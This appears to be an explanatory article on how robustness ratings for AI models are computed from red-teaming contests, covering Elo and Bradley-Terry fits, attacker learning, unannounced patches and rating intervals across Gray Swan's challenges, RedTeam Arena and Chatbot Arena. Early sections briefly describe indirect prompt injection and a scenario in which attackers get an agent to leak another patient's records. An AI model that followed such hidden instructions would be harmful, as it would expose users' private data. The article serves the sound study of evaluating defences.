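# Rating AI robustness when attackers learn and models are patched during the contest

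## What a robustness rating measures and why change over time confuses it

A robustness rating is a number that summarises how well an AI model resists people who try to make it break its rules. Such ratings are usually based on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Some of the largest red-teaming exercises are public contests with prize money and a scoreboard. The method for calculating the ratings comes from chess, where a player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses. It can also be used for AI models, but it has a serious problem when attackers improve with practice and developers change their models, because a contest may then have no participant that stays the same long enough to measure the others against.

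### How a contest works

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on the online arena of Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 AI models, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The models worked as agents, meaning they could use simulated tools as well as write text. Each of the 44 scenarios had a forbidden behaviour. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that held 100 patients' records but was allowed to look up only the current user's, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's file. Some attackers argued with the agent directly. Others hid instructions in material the agent would read, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

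The contest had four stages, called waves, each of which opened with new tasks or new models. An automated judge gave a quick first ruling on each submission, and experts from government AI institutes heard appeals. The contest awarded $171,800 through several leaderboards for total breaks, speed and being first.

Attackers did not know which company's model they were facing. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a later contest on the same platform, the organisers gave each participant a different set of invented model names so that reputation would not steer people towards particular targets (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The general rules of Gray Swan's arena forbid bots, second accounts and sharing successful attacks before the prizes are awarded, which helps each attacker's record reflect their own skill. But challenges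 stay open after the prizes end, and contests are repeated. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in late 2025, in the first quarter of 2026, and then in April, June, July and August. Results therefore accumulate over months in which much else can change.

### The break rate and its denominators

An attempt is one try by an attacker to make a model do something its rules forbid. A break is an attempt that the judge accepts as successful. The break rate, which papers often call the attack success rate (ASR), is breaks divided by attempts. Contests count attempts in different ways, which can change the rate.

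In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, participants could try an attack and read the agent's answer before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The contest recorded 271,588 tries, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 breaks. The same people attacking the same models therefore had a break rate of 3.2% per try or 12.8% per submission. Dziemian and colleagues report the rate per try. The gap was far wider in HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest in which people tried to make a chatbot print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) found in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* that 7.7% of the prompts in the practice area succeeded, compared with 83.2% of those entered for the leaderboard, because people mostly submit what they have already seen work.

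The 2025 challenge used another denominator, the user session, which can contain many messages. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an average of 12.7%, but its totals of about 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts come to roughly 3.4%.

A different measure is the share of behaviours on which at least one attack against the model succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest break rate in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 0.5%, yet attackers broke it on 13 of 37 behaviours. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a break rate of 8.5%, and attackers broke it on all 37. In the 2025 challenge, attackers broke every model on every behaviour, so all the models scored the same on this measure.

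This share depends heavily on how often people try. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack method got 392 tries at each harmful request and the other got one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%. Over 392 independent tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success, so the comparison was weak evidence about which method was better. Anyone running an agent that strangers can probe all day has good reason to ask whether it ever breaks. The rate per attempt is easier to use for comparing models, and rating systems start from it.

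### From break rates to ratings

A model's raw break rate depends on its attackers as well as its robustness, so a model with a low rate may be robust or may have faced weak attackers. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) used language models as attackers and found that their average success rose with their general capability.

Rating models try to separate the two. They give each attacker a number called skill and each AI model a number called robustness, and they predict every attempt from the difference:

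P(break) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(skill − robustness)))

When skill equals robustness, the probability of a break, P, is one half. P rises with skill and falls with robustness. Solving for the difference gives ln(P / (1 − P)) = skill − robustness. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the logit of P, so skill and robustness are both measured in logits. One extra logit of skill multiplies the odds of a break by about 2.7.

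Scoreboards usually use the chess scale. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts logits to this scale by multiplying them by 400/ln 10, or about 174 points per logit, and adding 1,500 by convention. A gap of 400 points then means a tenfold change in the odds. If the same attackers faced both models, break rates of 0.5% and 8.5% are about 2.9 logits, or 507 points, apart.

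Elo, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, fits these numbers one result at a time. Before each attempt, the formula gives a probability p of a break. Afterwards the attacker's skill changes by K × (result − p), where the result is 1 for a break and 0 for a failure, and the model's robustness changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If K is 0.1 logits, the attacker's skill is 0 and the model's robustness is 3.5, a break raises the attacker's skill by 0.097 and lowers the model's robustness by 0.097. A failure is much more likely, so it moves each rating by only 0.003. Each update is a small step towards ratings that would have made the latest result more likely. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) describes this as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step. The larger K is, the more recent results dominate the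 ratings and the less steady the ratings are.

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses the same formula but fits the whole record at once. It finds the ratings that make the observed breaks and failed attacks jointly most likely. With those ratings, the predicted number of breaks matches the actual number for each attacker and each model. If nobody has broken a model, the best fit would raise its robustness without limit, so practical versions add a small penalty for extreme ratings. The order of results doesn't affect the ratings. LMSYS, which runs *Chatbot Arena*, a site that ranks chatbots by public vote, explains that this approach assumes that nobody's performance changes.

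Giving each participant a single number simplifies real competitions, though it is often useful. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the formula on eight sets of results, including chess, tennis and votes on chatbots, and rejected it for all eight. They also found that players' skills and how they were paired changed over time. Even so, Elo often predicted the next result better than more complex systems did, especially when each player had few games.

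### What drifts during a contest

Drift means any change over time in attacker skill, the attacker pool, the models, the tasks or the judge. Any of these changes can raise or lower the break rate.

Attackers learn during the contest because they see the agent's answer immediately and can adjust their next attempt. A model that enters late therefore faces attackers who have had weeks of practice. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 challenge late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that the timing may have inflated o3's break rate.

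The pool of attackers can change even if no attacker's skill does. Suppose half the attempts on a model of robustness 3.5 come from attackers of skill 0, who succeed 2.9% of the time, and half from attackers of skill −2, who succeed 0.4% of the time. The overall rate is 1.7%. If the weaker attackers give up, the rate rises to 2.9% although nobody has learned anything. Such departures are hard to detect from outside. Schulhoff and colleagues report that submissions to HackAPrompt declined slowly over the contest, but we can't tell from a falling count which attackers left.

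New waves bring new tasks, and models have different weaknesses. Across all models in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the break rate was 4.8% in scenarios with text-based tools and 3.1% in scenarios where the agent operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with break rates of 0.6% for tools and 1.1% for computer use. A wave with many computer-use tasks would therefore make it look worse relative to most of its rivals, even if the model had not changed.

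Judges are a less obvious source of drift. Suppose half of all attempts really break a model. A judge that recognises 90% of real breaks but also counts 30% of failed attempts as breaks will report a break rate of 60%. One that recognises 76% and wrongly counts 16% will report 46%. Both judges are right 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues use these rates to show how one judge can make two equally safe models look different, and the arithmetic is the same when organisers replace the judge halfway through a contest. After the 2025 challenge, the organisers applied a stricter judge to select attacks for a benchmark. If they had switched during the contest, every model would probably have seemed to improve. Keeping the same judge does not remove the problem entirely. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured how an AI judge's verdicts vary between runs, even with a fixed version and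 settings meant to make its output repeatable.

Finally, developers patch their models. A patch is a change to a model or its safeguards, announced or not, that may alter the model's robustness. LMSYS notes that models that companies host on their own servers can change behaviour without notice, so outsiders have to infer a patch from the results.

### Why common progress is invisible

Consider a rating system that gives each attacker i a skill s_i and each model j a robustness r_j, and predicts that attacker i breaks model j with logit s_i − r_j. Adding the same constant c to every skill and robustness leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because (s_i + c) − (r_j + c) = s_i − r_j. Any record of breaks and failures is therefore equally likely under the old and new ratings, so no number of contest results can provide evidence for one set over the other.

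The same holds over time. If the ratings are s_i(t) and r_j(t), we can add any function of the date, c(t), to all of them, and it cancels in the subtraction on every date. A year in which all attackers and all models gained one logit therefore leaves the same record as a year in which none of them changed.

| Skill | Robustness | Difference | Predicted break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | −3.5 | 2.9% |
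| 1 | 4.5 | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| 0 | 4.5 | −4.5 | 1.1% |

An attacker of skill 0 breaks a model of robustness 3.5 in 2.9% of attempts. If practice raises the attacker's skill by one logit and a patch raises the model's robustness by one logit, the rate stays at 2.9%. The patch still helps, because without it the improved attacker would succeed 7.6% of the time. Against the original attacker, the patch would have cut the rate to 1.1%.

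Contest results determine the ratings up to this common shift, provided that the attackers and models form one connected network. If two sets of ratings make the same prediction for an attacker and a model that met, the attacker's skill and the model's robustness must shift by the same amount between the two sets. Chains of these pairs link everyone in the network, so all the ratings must shift by that amount. If the network splits into separate pieces, for example because a new wave has both new attackers and new models, each piece can shift by its own amount. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti similarly state that if one group of players in a game never meets the rest, nobody can estimate the ratings that would compare them.

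Software must set the constant by convention. *Alternative ranking measures to predict international football results* (2024) makes the logarithms of the teams' strengths sum to zero. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) lets strengths vary over time but fixes their total at every moment, which rules out common drift by assumption. Elo's updates do something similar, since one side gains what the other loses. The scale can still shift as new players arrive with a starting rating and departing players take their points with them. For this reason, Leonelli's study of men's tennis from 1968 to 2025, *How exceptional was the Big Three era?* (2026), measures each player against those ranked tenth to hundredth at the time, rather than comparing the absolute ratings of champions from different decades.

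Determining c(t) requires information from outside the results. If organisers know that one model did not change between January and June, its robustness was the same on both dates, so c must be the same too. An unchanged participant like this is called an anchor. The tasks and the judge must also stay the same, because a more lenient judge would look like better attackers. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates AI agents at games, ties each new wave to the average rating of unchanged baseline models, which it holds fixed. Rerunning recorded attacks on later models follows the same logic. A buyer choosing between two models on sale today needs only their relative standing, but anyone asking whether models are becoming safer against earlier attackers also needs c(t).

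### What to ask of a rating

A rating should respond when a developer patches a model. Suppose attackers break a model in 2.9% of 10,000 attempts, and then a patch brings the rate down to 1.1% for the next 1,000. Pooling all the results gives about 2.7%, which nearly hides the change. A rating that drops the old results would show the change, but it would be based on only about 11 breaks. Even if the attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 2%, and repeated tries by one person are not independent. How quickly to drop old results is therefore a compromise between hiding changes and relying on too little data, and the right setting depends on how often models change.

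That range is a rating interval, a range of plausible values with a stated coverage such as 95%. Basic Elo doesn't provide one. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls it a "fundamental weakness" that Elo treats all ratings as equally precise. For AI models, the interval should also widen as the evidence ages, because the model may have been patched since the last attack.

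A rating should not credit a model for facing weak attackers, either. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports an extreme case of unearned credit, from a test bed that pits automated attackers against separate defence programs placed in front of an AI model. One deliberately minimal defence had a perfect score over thirty rounds even though it blocked nothing, because the model behind it refused all thirty attacks unaided. In a contest, a model that meets only attackers of skill −2 can have an equally impressive record. The skill term in the formula corrects for this only if those attackers have also tried other models that stronger people have attacked. When a model's only opponents are newcomers who have attacked nothing else, its low break rate is compatible with almost any robustness, so its rating should have a wide interval.

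## RedTeam Arena: rating players, models and prompts after every game

RedTeam Arena is a website where the public tries to make language models say things they would normally refuse to say. LMSYS launched it in September 2024 with the BASI community and Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker (someone who gets models to break their rules). After every game, the site updates its leaderboard using an extended version of the Elo formula. The formula is public, so we can work out how quickly a rating would respond to a patch.

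RedTeam Arena's first game was Bad Words. According to the site's code repository, the game draws a model and a "naughty phrase" at random, and the player has 60 seconds to make the model say the phrase. Each game is one attempt, and it counts as a break if the model says the phrase in time. Because the draw is random, players can't raise their ratings by seeking out weak models.

The game tests only whether a player can get a model to say a rude phrase within a minute. LMSYS's launch post, *RedTeam Arena*, describes easily persuaded models as more controllable, which may be good or bad depending on the use. It also mentions thousands of participants, so a rating system had plenty of players to rank.

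### Extended Elo

Ordinary Elo has two sides, but a game of Bad Words has a player, a model and a target phrase. LMSYS calls the phrase the prompt, although the player writes the messages that the model receives. Extended Elo gives each of the three its own coefficient β:

P(player wins) = exp(β_player) / (exp(β_player) + exp(β_model + β_prompt))

This adds one term to the earlier rating formula. The logit of a break is now skill − robustness − difficulty, where difficulty is the phrase's coefficient. For a player of skill 0, a model of robustness 2.5 and a phrase of difficulty 1, the logit is −3.5 and the predicted break rate is 2.9%. If the phrase's difficulty is 0 instead, the predicted rate is 7.6%.

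The result of each game is a number Y, which the launch post defines as 1 if the player "won (or forfeited)" and 0 otherwise. Read literally, this gives a player who quits the same credit as one who breaks the model. This may be a mistake, since a leaderboard that rewards quitting would be easy to climb, but the same wording appears in Arena's *An Open-Source, Community-driven Jailbreaking Platform*, the copy of the post on the leaderboard's current site. If the software works this way, the effect could be large. For example, if players broke a model in 2.9% of games and forfeited another 5%, the recorded break rate would be 7.9%, and the model would look about one logit less robust than it is.

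The update after each game works as in ordinary Elo, with a learning rate η in place of K, but it moves three coefficients. Each step reduces the binary cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If p is the predicted probability of a break, the steps are:

- skill changes by +η(Y − p)
- robustness changes by −η(Y − p)
- difficulty changes by −η(Y − p)

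LMSYS could have used ordinary Elo by treating each combination of model and phrase as a separate opponent. With M models and R phrases, that would require M × R ratings, whereas Extended Elo needs only M + R. For 20 models and 500 phrases, 10,000 games would provide an average of one game per combination, which is almost useless, but 500 per model and 20 per phrase. If M and R grow in proportion, M × R grows quadratically, while M + R grows linearly. LMSYS calls this a quadratic saving in sample size.

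The saving depends on the assumption that a phrase's difficulty, measured in logits, is the same for every model. A developer who trains a model to refuse one particular slur breaks that assumption. Extended Elo has no coefficient for that combination of model and phrase, so it spreads the change over the model's general robustness and the phrase's general difficulty.

The third coefficient also makes the ratings harder to determine. Adding the same constant to every skill and every robustness never changes the predictions. In Extended Elo, neither does adding a constant to every model's robustness and subtracting it from every phrase's difficulty. We therefore can't tell from the results whether all the models improved together or all the phrases became harder.

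### How long an old result lasts

Suppose a model's rating is wrong by an amount e, perhaps because its developer has just patched it, and the other coefficients are correct and stay fixed. The true break probability then differs from the predicted one by about p(1 − p)e, because p(1 − p) is the slope of the probability curve at p. The update removes a fraction η of that difference, on average, so after one game the remaining error is about

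e × (1 − ηp(1 − p))

Each further game multiplies the error by the same factor, so the error halves after roughly ln 2 / (ηp(1 − p)) games. This half-life measures the rule's rate of forgetting. The table gives it for η = 0.05, an illustrative value.

| Break rate | Half-life in games | Expected breaks in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 28 |
| 10% | 154 | 15 |
| 2.8% | 510 | 14 |
| 0.5% | 2,790 | 14 |

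With the same step, the rating of a model with a 2.8% break rate adjusts about nine times more slowly than that of a model that loses half its games. For robust models, the half-life is roughly a fixed number of breaks, about 14 here, however many games that takes. A scoreboard that uses this rule is therefore slowest to reflect changes in the models that resist attack best.

Some of this slowness is unavoidable. When a model almost never breaks, another failed attack is hardly surprising, so it gives any rating method little information about the model's exact robustness. But a method could take larger steps when a rating is more uncertain, and Extended Elo uses the same step size whether a model has played ten games or ten thousand.

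*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) gives a time constant of 4/η games for ordinary Elo, which is the formula above with p = 50%. After that many games, an error has shrunk to about 37% of its original size. With η = 0.05, the time constant is 80 games, and multiplying by ln 2 gives the 55 in the table. Szczecinski's rule of thumb is to wait two or three time constants before treating a rating as settled. That is 160 to 240 games at a 50% break rate and roughly 1,500 to 2,200 at 2.8%.

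The half-life is an approximation for small errors. After a larger change, the speed of correction also depends on the direction of the change. Suppose a model's rating correctly predicts a 2.9% break rate, and an update then makes the model one logit worse, raising the true rate to 7.6%. The average correction per game starts at η × (0.076 − 0.029), or 0.0023 logits. If the update had instead made the model one logit better, lowering the true rate to 1.1%, the correction would start at η × (0.029 − 0.011), or 0.0009 logits. The rating would initially fall about two and a half times as fast in the first case as it would rise in the second.

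The gap widens as the corrections proceed. If the rating moves by the average update after each game, it covers half of the one-logit worsening in about 270 games but needs about 880 to cover half of the improvement. This bias is useful for detecting a weakened model early, but it also makes the leaderboard slow to show that a developer has fixed a weakness.

### Who absorbs an unannounced patch

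The update changes the player's and the phrase's ratings by the same amount as the patched model's, because it doesn't use any information about which of the three caused the unexpected result. The calculations above assumed that only the model's rating moves.

If a developer makes a model one logit more robust without announcing it, the next players to draw that model succeed less often than their ratings predict. Their skill ratings fall and the difficulty ratings of their phrases rise, although the players are as skilled as before and the phrases are unchanged. Across all games played with the patched model, the total loss in player ratings and the total gain in phrase ratings each equal the total gain in the model's robustness rating, so only a third of the combined adjustment goes to the rating that should change.

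Other games then correct much of the error. When an underrated player draws unpatched models, the player beats them more often than predicted and recovers the lost points. Those models' robustness ratings fall slightly too low until games against other players restore them. Because Bad Words draws models and phrases at random, it spreads the errors thinly. If 500 players share a total loss of one logit equally, each loses 0.002 logits, or about a third of a point on the chess scale.

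The repair would fail if a player, a model and a phrase appeared only together. After a patch that made the model one logit more robust, the model's robustness rating and the phrase's difficulty rating would each rise by a third of a logit, and the player's skill rating would fall by a third. The prediction would then be correct, so the ratings would stop moving on average, but all three would be wrong. A contest in which a few experts concentrate on one model is closer to this situation than Bad Words is.

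When a change affects every game, most of it appears in the ratings of the smallest group. Suppose there are 1,000 players, 20 models and 500 phrases, and every player improves by one logit and keeps playing. The players' total gain in rated skill must equal the models' total loss in rated robustness and also the phrases' total loss in rated difficulty. Because there are so few models, each has lost about 0.94 logits by the time the predictions are right again, while each phrase has lost 0.04 and each player has gained only 0.02. The leaderboard would show the models getting weaker when in fact the players had improved.

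Educational software has a related problem when it rates pupils and exercises from the same answers. Bolsinova, Gergely and Brinkhuis (2025) simulated such systems in *Keeping Elo alive* and found that Elo ratings are generally biased and that their variance depends on the setting.

Matching players with phrases that give them about an even chance would make each game move the ratings more, since p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, but it can also inflate the spread of the ratings. *Tracking with (Un)Certainty* simulated 200 learners and 50 exercises matched in roughly this way, with a step of 0.25. The spread of the ratings passed the true spread after about a fifth of the games and kept growing. The random draw in Bad Words is slower, but it avoids this feedback between the ratings and the choice of opponents.

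### Noise, order and the missing interval

A larger η shortens the half-life but makes the ratings noisier. Because the step size η is fixed, lucky and unlucky results keep moving the ratings even if no player, model or phrase changes. Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, proved that ordinary Elo ratings end up fluctuating permanently around values that are usually somewhat biased. For small steps, the average error is at most of the order of the square root of the step size, so halving that bound requires a step one quarter the size.

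Szczecinski approximates the variance of a rating as η/2, in squared logits. The break rate doesn't appear in this formula because rare breaks slow the arrival of noise and the correction of errors by the same factor. A robust model's rating is therefore as noisy as a weak model's but much slower to respond. As a rough guide, the formula gives the following trade-off for Extended Elo.

| η | Half-life at 50% | Half-life at 2.8% | Standard deviation of a rating |
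|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 277 games | 2,550 games | 0.07 logits (12 points) |
| 0.05 | 55 games | 510 games | 0.16 logits (27 points) |
| 0.20 | 14 games | 127 games | 0.32 logits (55 points) |

For comparison, the usual chess values of K, 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices, correspond to about 0.09 and 0.18 logits. The launch post gives no value for η, so readers can't tell which row best describes the leaderboard.

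Noise also makes the gaps between ratings look too large. Szczecinski simulated 30 players with steps equivalent to about 0.11 and 0.34 logits. Predicting results well from the noisy ratings required dividing the gaps by about 1.13 with the smaller step and 1.45 with the larger one. Ratings that have not yet settled can instead be too close together. A new model with a true robustness of 3.5 that starts at zero and faces players and phrases rated zero needs about 700 games at η = 0.05 to reach 3, including about 500 to get from 2 to 3. Szczecinski also found that six years of FIFA's ranking of men's football teams had not been enough for most national teams' ratings to settle.

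The order of games also affects Elo ratings. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated 1,000 games between two language models, shuffled the results repeatedly and recalculated the ratings each time. When one model won at least 60% of the games, the ranking was stable. When the two were nearly equal, ratings from a single order could rank the worse model first, especially with a large K. Averaging over at least 100 random orders made the rankings much more stable.

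Boubdir and colleagues recommend this averaging on the explicit assumption that language models have fixed abilities. If developers patch the models, shuffling mixes games from before and after the patch and removes the evidence of any change. With η = 0.05 and an initial break rate of 2.8%, a model's rating falls by nearly half a logit if players break it ten times in quick succession. If the same ten breaks had come about 1,000 games earlier, only about a quarter of that loss would remain. This difference is an accident of timing if the model has not changed, but the rating should reflect it if a developer has repaired the model since the breaks.

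The launch post describes no rating intervals, which would help readers judge which differences to take seriously. *Tracking with (Un)Certainty* points out that Elo ratings have no known error distribution, even when abilities are constant. Without standard errors, it notes, a school can't test whether an exercise became harder after an intervention. The same problem arises when testing whether a patch worked. Szczecinski's rough substitute is to call one competitor better only if the ratings differ by at least √η logits. At η = 0.05, that is 0.22 logits, or 39 points, and gives about 84% confidence. This threshold accounts only for the random spread of settled ratings, not for recent changes to a model.

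### The case for a simple rule

LMSYS replaced online Elo on its chat leaderboard in December 2023 with a Bradley-Terry fit, which gave steadier ratings and precise intervals. Its return to an online rule for RedTeam Arena nine months later is still defensible. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil say that both the benefit and the drawback of the online score is that "it never converges". Unlike a fit that weights all games equally, it adapts when results start to follow a new pattern, and nobody has to specify when models change or by how much. Elo has also predicted results well in games where its assumptions fail.

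The choice of η still implies something about how fast models change. Suppose a model's robustness takes a random step of typical size w after every game. The variance of the rating's error is then approximately

η/2 + w² / (2ηp(1 − p))

The first term comes from noise and the second from the rating lagging behind the model. Their sum is smallest when η = w/√(p(1 − p)). If w is 0.01 logits, the best step is 0.02 for a model with a 50% break rate and 0.06 for one with a 2.8% break rate. No single η is best for both, and choosing the right value for either requires knowing w, which the simple rule was supposed to avoid.

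Patches fit this picture badly anyway, because a model may stay the same for months and then change by a logit overnight. The best step size is small before the patch and large just after it. An organiser who knew the patch date could raise η for that model for a few hundred games, but can't time this for an unannounced patch.

### The write-up and the data

LMSYS promised to publish a write-up of the method and, after a short delay for responsible disclosure, the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues published the write-up as an article in 2024 and named RedTeam Arena as a user of the online method. They cover any number of components on each side, but they don't report the platform's η or any intervals for its ratings.

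The article also adds an optional term of strength λ that pulls all coefficients towards zero. As written, the pull applies after every game, even to models that did not play, so it is a second kind of forgetting. It would affect robust models most. Suppose λ is 0.0001, η is 0.05, and a model with a true break rate of 2.9% plays one game in twenty. In the simplest version of the term, which subtracts λ from any positive rating, the pull and the corrections balance when the predicted break rate is about 6.9%. If the other ratings are right, the model's rating then understates its robustness by about 0.9 logits. The launch post's formula has no such term, and the article doesn't specify whether the platform used one.

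The data do not appear to have been released. In October 2026, more than two years after the launch, Arena's copy of the launch post still included a promise to release them after "a short responsible disclosure delay". There also appears to be no public announcement that the platform has closed. Without the game records, outsiders can't refit the ratings with another η, count the forfeits or check whether any model changed while its rating was accumulating.

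## Chatbot Arena: treating every model as unchanging

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better answer, a tie, or "both are bad". LMSYS launched the site in 2023, and Arena, a company formerly called LMArena, now runs it. The votes measure which answers people prefer, not how well models resist attack, but the ranking uses the same formula as the ratings in red-teaming contests. The ranking is also the most studied example of a rating rule with no forgetting, which means old votes count as much as new ones.

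### The move away from Elo

Chatbot Arena began with online Elo, the rule that RedTeam Arena later extended, but LMSYS found the ratings too variable. It first tried to choose a K-factor that kept ratings steady while letting new models climb quickly, then settled on shuffling the votes 1,000 times and recalculating the ratings for each order. This gave stable scores, but the intervals from those runs were too wide because they described the uncertainty of a single Elo run.

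In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, LMSYS stopped updating ratings one game at a time and instead fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the whole record. It reasoned that, unlike with chess players, it held every result in one place, and that most of the models had published weights, so their performance should not change. Both methods gave almost the same average ratings and ranking. The main gain was that the confidence intervals now reflected how many votes each model had.

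The new assumption also changed how LMSYS counted votes. It had treated GPT-4 as one model, although OpenAI's service had switched from the March 2023 version to the June version on 27 June. Rated separately, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that predicts a 57% win rate for the older one. But the site's users might have changed over the summer, and the March version had no votes against the models that joined after July. LMSYS therefore put the March version back on the site, where it still did well in its first 1,000 new votes. Bringing back an old version is a good way to tell whether the model or the users have changed, but it works only while the developer keeps that version available.

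### The likelihood and the bootstrap

The fit predicts each vote with the earlier rating formula, using the difference between two models' ratings, θ_i − θ_j, instead of skill − robustness. Let p be the predicted probability that model i wins. Let y be 1 if model i wins, 0 if it loses and ½ for a tie, since LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. The fit finds the ratings that maximise the log-likelihood, summed over all votes:

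ℓ(θ) = Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

In a red-teaming contest, y is 1 for a break. The ratings in this formula have no dates.

LMSYS calculated the rating intervals with the bootstrap. From n recorded votes, the software draws n at random with replacement, so some votes appear several times and others not at all. It fits the ratings to this new set and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of a model's refitted ratings form its 95% interval. This interval estimates how much the rating would vary if the site collected another n votes under the same conditions.

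According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site replaced the bootstrap with a faster formula in July 2025, after checking that the two gave nearly identical intervals. The formula also assumes constant conditions.

### What the current code assumes

LMArena has published *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code that it says powers all its leaderboards. The example on the package's public page fits ratings from three columns: the first model, the second model and the winner. It uses no dates, and its sample output gives Gemini 2.5 Pro one rating, 1124, with a 95% interval of 1118 to 1131. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) also note in *Leaderboard Hacking*, a paper mainly about vote manipulation, that the current code assumes models do not change.

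The code can weight votes by how often a pairing appears, but it doesn't weight them by when people voted. Since May 2026 the fit has included terms for two biases that Arena found in a new source of votes: a preference for the answer on the left, and an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Neither term lets a model's strength change over time.

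The organisers sometimes discard old votes by hand. On 12 July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason in the changelog. In November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, Arena anchored the scores on a separate leaderboard for agents to a set of established models, so that a model's score would not fall just because the field had improved.

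### A narrow interval around the wrong rate

Suppose attackers break a model in 2% of 10,000 attempts. The developer patches it, and attackers then break it in 1% of 10,000 more. The pooled record has 300 breaks in 20,000 attempts, a break rate of 1.5%. The usual 95% interval is

1.5% ± 1.96 × √(0.015 × 0.985 / 20,000)

or about 1.33% to 1.67%. The model never had a break rate in that range.

The bootstrap gives practically the same interval, because it draws from a pool of 300 breaks and 19,700 failures. A model with a constant break rate of 1.5% could have left exactly the same pool. More data make the problem worse:

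| Attempts before patch | Attempts after patch | Pooled 95% interval | True rates it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.75% to 2.25% | Both |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.33% to 1.67% | Neither |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 1.45% to 1.55% | Neither |

The interval is a reasonable estimate of the average rate over the whole period, but a buyer wants to know the current rate. The pooled interval would not include 1% until attackers had made about 240,000 attempts on the patched model. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena recorded only slightly more attempts than that across all its models.

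The mistake can also change the ranking. Arena calculates a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Suppose a rival had a steady break rate of 1.15% over 20,000 attempts, with an interval of 1.00% to 1.30%. The rival would rank clearly above the patched model, although the patched model is now slightly more robust.

The change is easy to find by looking at the dates. The break rates before and after the patch differ by nearly six standard errors, far too much to be due to chance.

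### Changing prompts and withdrawn models

A static fit can also go wrong when the models stay the same but the prompts change. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* with four models and two kinds of task. The table shows each model's average assigned win rate against the other three, counting a tie as half a win.

| Model | Average score on Task 1 | Average score on Task 2 |
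|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 67% |
| B | 72% | 40% |
| C | 53% | 30% |
| D | 27% | 63% |

The first 1,000 battles mostly used Task 1, and the next 1,000 shifted towards Task 2. All four models stayed throughout in one version, while D left after the first phase in the other. Singh and colleagues fitted both sets of results with Arena's own code. Withdrawing D changed the entire ranking, placing A and D lower than they should have been and B and C higher.

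This follows from the win rates. D left with a record made mostly on its weak task. B and C then did not have to face D on Task 2, where they would usually have lost, while A missed battles against D that it would have won 80% of the time. If each phase had used only one task and paired the models equally often, the order would have been A, B, D, C if D had stayed and B, A, C, D if it had left. D's departure would have moved first place from A to B, although both stayed to the end.

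Singh and colleagues chose the win rates in their simulation, so it shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how much it has affected the real leaderboard. The site has both changing prompts and many withdrawals, however. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. By spring 2025, 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and had complained about how rarely those models appeared.

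The prompts have continued to change. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats, which tend to have longer, harder prompts and more coding. It added votes of this kind going back to March, but models retired before then have none.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's other claims, including those about private testing, but does not address the withdrawal simulation. It promised to mark retired models clearly, and the site's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says a public list now records them. The policy also claims that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased no matter how often the site shows each model.

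That would be true if a model's chance of beating a given rival stayed constant, but in the simulation it changes. With one task per phase, giving every pair equal weight would still produce the order B, A, C, D, because reweighting the old results cannot replace the Task 2 battles that D never played. A red-teaming contest would have the same problem if a model left before a wave of tasks it was good at resisting.

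### Voters who became harder to please

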